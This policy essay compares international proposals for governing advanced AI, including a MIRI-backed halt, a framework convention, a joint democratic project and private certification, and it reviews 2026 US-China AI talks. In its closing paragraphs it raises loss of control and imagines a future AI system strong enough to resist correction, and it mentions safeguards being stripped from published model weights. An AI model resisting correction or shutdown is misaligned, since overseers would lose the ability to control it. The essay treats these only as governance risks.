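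Between the two rivals, the main penalty for resuming training would be that the other side would resume too. This threat deters cheating only if inspectors detect it early. For example, a forbidden training run might take 100 days. If inspectors need 30 days to detect it and governments need 60 more to respond, only ten days remain. Faster chips or better algorithms could easily shorten the run enough to eliminate that margin.

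Denying a violator chips is less dangerous than bombing it, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. But China already sees export controls on chips as a way to hold it back. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, criticises "export controls and technological blockades" for leaving less room for cooperation and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. If the United States restricts chips whether or not China follows safety rules, the restrictions give China no reason to comply. They could become a penalty for cheating only if the United States agreed to relax them when inspectors found that China was complying.

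### An internationally coordinated halt

MIRI proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence until it was safe to continue. People could keep using current AI systems. An earlier draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relied mainly on limiting the computing power used to build a system. The MIRI agreement adds detailed monitoring of chips and a ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

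The research ban exists because better algorithms can make a fixed computing limit useless. Suppose developers needed only a quarter as much computing each year to train an equally good model. After five years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^27 today. Without a ban on the research, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary computers.

The ban on research reaches further into domestic life than any other part of the agreement. Research consists of conversations, notes and ideas, which are harder to inspect than chips in a building. To find out whether a mathematician was working on a forbidden algorithm, inspectors might have to interview her or read her messages. Countries that protect free inquiry would have to limit it, and a dictatorship could use the ban to watch any scientist it distrusted. The agreement could reduce this danger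 by banning only a short list of topics and relying on whistleblowers, but more violations would then be missed.

In the latest version of the text, published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) say they believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They add that AI progress could make it less effective and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

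Other countries might also stay out of the agreement and race ahead. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect violations without including every country. This is convincing for countries that cannot make their own advanced chips, but not for China, so the plan depends on China joining.

In Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the halt comes after an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to stop dangerous AI development when governments decide to. They compare the combination with a race by the US government to control AI worldwide, with light regulation like today's, and with a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. These are their ratings of the remaining risks:

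| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings come from people who favour a halt, but even they give it a medium risk of bad lock-in. One concern is that the halt could last for decades, and somebody would have to decide when to end it. If ending it required agreement between the United States and China, either country could prolong it for everyone. But a halt would also stop any one project from gaining enough power to rule everyone, which is a large benefit for political diversity.

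An Off Switch should be easier to agree on than an immediate halt, because governments that disagree about the danger can still want the ability to stop. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against smaller first steps like this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. That advice depends on the belief, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% would have much more reason to begin with the Off Switch.

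### A framework convention and a joint project

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from a Canadian research institute, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes that states first agree on general aims and then add detailed protocols on particular subjects (Cass-Beggs, Clare et al., 2024). Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and a protocol limiting chlorofluorocarbons in 1987.

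The convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future. A protocol on public safety would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules. Developers of higher-risk systems would need licences based on common standards. Only an international joint laboratory could build and run very high-risk systems, and nobody could build extremely risky ones until there were adequate safety measures.

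A council would make the political decisions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and another body would settle disputes. A core group of states could start the protocol, but it should eventually apply to everyone.

This structure lets states agree on something before they have settled the hardest questions. But the protocols may never follow, or important countries may not join them. The United States, for example, signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but never ratified it. The possible protocols also cover manipulation, military AI and the sharing of benefits. A government that wants an agreement only on preventing catastrophe could sign just the safety protocol, if the convention did not make the others compulsory.

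Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", a joint project of democracies, would instead build AGI under shared control. It could begin sooner because its nine founding members would not have to reach an agreement with China first.

| | Halt | Framework convention | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | A coalition led by the United States and China | A core group of states | The United States and eight allies |
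| Who may build the most advanced AI | Nobody, until it is safe | A joint laboratory, except for systems that pose an extreme risk | The project |
| What others must accept | Monitoring of chips and limits on research | Licences for higher-risk systems | No large training runs without approval |
| Main danger to diversity | Surveillance of research, and a halt with no end | A growing list of protocols | Control of AGI by a few allies |

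Barnett and Scher give no rating for a joint project. It should carry less risk of tyranny than a purely American project and a similar risk of war, but it does nothing by itself to make AGI controllable. People who think developers will soon solve that problem have a reason to prefer the joint project, while those who expect it to take decades should prefer a halt.

### Can a pact avoid watching every use of AI?

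A critic may say that none of these limits would stay narrow, because AI is useful for almost everything. A model that helps a student with biology can also help a terrorist with a pathogen. To prevent every dangerous use, a government would have to monitor what everyone asked AI models, which comes close to the surveillance Bostrom imagined.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives several reasons to take this worry seriously. He argues that rules about how people use AI can easily become onerous, and that even good ones would not address every danger. He also thinks nobody is likely to gain complete control over AI development. He expects an ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $1 million in three years, and inspectors who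 began with a handful of companies would have to watch thousands.

Ball proposes instead that governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to join and met the standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The bodies could try different methods and compete, which is a form of political experiment. But developers could decline to join, so the system could not guarantee that nobody built a catastrophic model.

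The usual reply to the surveillance objection is that a pact can regulate how AI is built without regulating how it is used. Ball partly agrees, noting that only a few firms build the most advanced systems and that the law can reach them fairly easily. A limit on very large training runs would not require anyone to read the questions a student puts to an AI system.

That reply works only while dangerous models are expensive to train. Once they become cheap, governments would have to monitor many more people, restrict research so that models stay expensive, or rely on defences such as vaccines and better computer security. Defences are best for political diversity, and a limit on training could give people time to build them. A pact could commit its members to building defences during that time, instead of assuming that inspectors would always keep up.

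Openly published models make the choice more urgent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and often remove the safeguards for little money. A pact would need to stop developers from publishing the few models capable of causing a catastrophe, because inspectors could not recover the copies later.

### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

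Chatham House thinks that the obstacles to an AI agreement are mainly structural and that a lasting one may emerge only after a crisis. The United States has no reason to let a treaty restrict its companies when it could regulate them itself. China will not open its models to outsiders. International bodies cannot enforce their decisions, private companies know far more than the officials who regulate them, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. In these conditions, governments will coordinate only when doing nothing would clearly do them more political harm than acting.

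Nuclear history gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. But they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 without any single disaster to prompt it.

In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) replies that rivals have often cooperated against shared threats, such as the thinning of the ozone layer and the spread of nuclear weapons. He argues that a shared sense of danger may be enough to bring them together even when they agree on little else. He supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, which would set common definitions, minimum safeguards and plans for responding together.

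His examples show that rivals can cooperate, but most of them are easier cases. A country that gave up chlorofluorocarbons lost very little military power, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI may lose a great deal if its rival cheats. A light compact avoids this problem by requiring countries to give up less, but it would also prevent less. It could make a stronger agreement easier to reach later, because officials would already have common definitions and know whom to call.

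Even if Chatham House is right, governments have a reason to prepare now. A treaty written in the weeks after a disaster would probably grant broad powers that would be hard to take back. If governments had already tested ways to verify limits on AI training and drafted expiry clauses, they could adopt a narrower one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start talks between their governments about AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the talks began in September as part of trade negotiations.

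Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and the channel for incidents, but they described the dialogue differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's state news agency called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

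The definition of "superintelligence" could matter in a treaty. Trump's officials use the word for AI in general, while MIRI uses it for systems that far surpass people in every strategically important activity. A ban on superintelligence would cover today's chatbots under the first definition but no existing system under the second. Before the US-China AI talks began, an American consultant expected them to start with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

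The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement leaves open which operations are "major" and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. In the more general Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

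The governments also disagree about what should come next. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for talks on "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports, but he said after meeting Xi that both leaders wanted regulations. Bessent wants American companies to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

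China gives up little by supporting global rules while nobody is proposing to inspect its laboratories. Tsinghua CISS, an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which lets the United States shape much of it. The United States asks for cooperation while tightening chip controls, as it did three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

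The two governments have therefore agreed to talk and to warn each other, and perhaps to keep people involved in some military decisions. They have not announced any limits on training, chip counts or inspections. The agreement is weak compared with what a halt would require, but it contradicts the strongest version of Chatham House's pessimism, because they reached it after a summer of smaller incidents rather than a catastrophe.

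### Who writes the values of the AI?

Even a perfectly enforced pact against catastrophe would not settle what AI systems should believe or whom they should obey. Governments already answer these questions differently. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which leaves officials to judge what neutrality means. American companies make many other choices themselves. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution describing the values it wants its model, Claude, to have.

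These choices could affect political diversity more than many laws do. If a billion people ask the same system about history, religion and politics, its developer has more influence than any newspaper ever had. Most countries do not build advanced models, so they may have to choose between American and Chinese ones, and would then depend on decisions made abroad. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

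A pact can limit many dangerous abilities without settling these questions. The number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on which political views the developer wants the model to express. Inspectors can test whether a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen without examining its answers about Taiwan. A country can usually change the political views a model expresses with a small amount of extra training, far below any limit in the table of training runs. Societies that adapted existing models could therefore keep their own values under the same limits.

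Values are harder to separate from the risk of losing control of AI. To reduce that risk, a pact might require every advanced AI to accept being shut down, stay within its assigned computers and tell inspectors the truth. These rules about how an AI should behave are values of a sort, but governments that agree on almost nothing else could accept them. The pact would have to let each society decide who may order a shutdown and what the AI should do when its own government tells it to help arrest peaceful critics.

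Letting each society decide which orders its AI systems must refuse could protect oppression, since a dictator with perfectly obedient AI police might never fall. But a pact requiring AI systems to refuse orders to oppress people would be a human rights agreement, and the dictator would probably not sign it.

The problem of values becomes much greater when members build an AI together. Under a halt, nobody has to agree on what values a superintelligence should have, because nobody may build one. Members of a joint project have to choose those values, and in Forethought's plan they would vote on them. The members of the framework convention's joint laboratory, who might include both the United States and China, would face the same choice. They could train several systems with different values, or one that helped each society within its own laws. Either way, they would have to decide before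 the system became powerful enough to resist correction.
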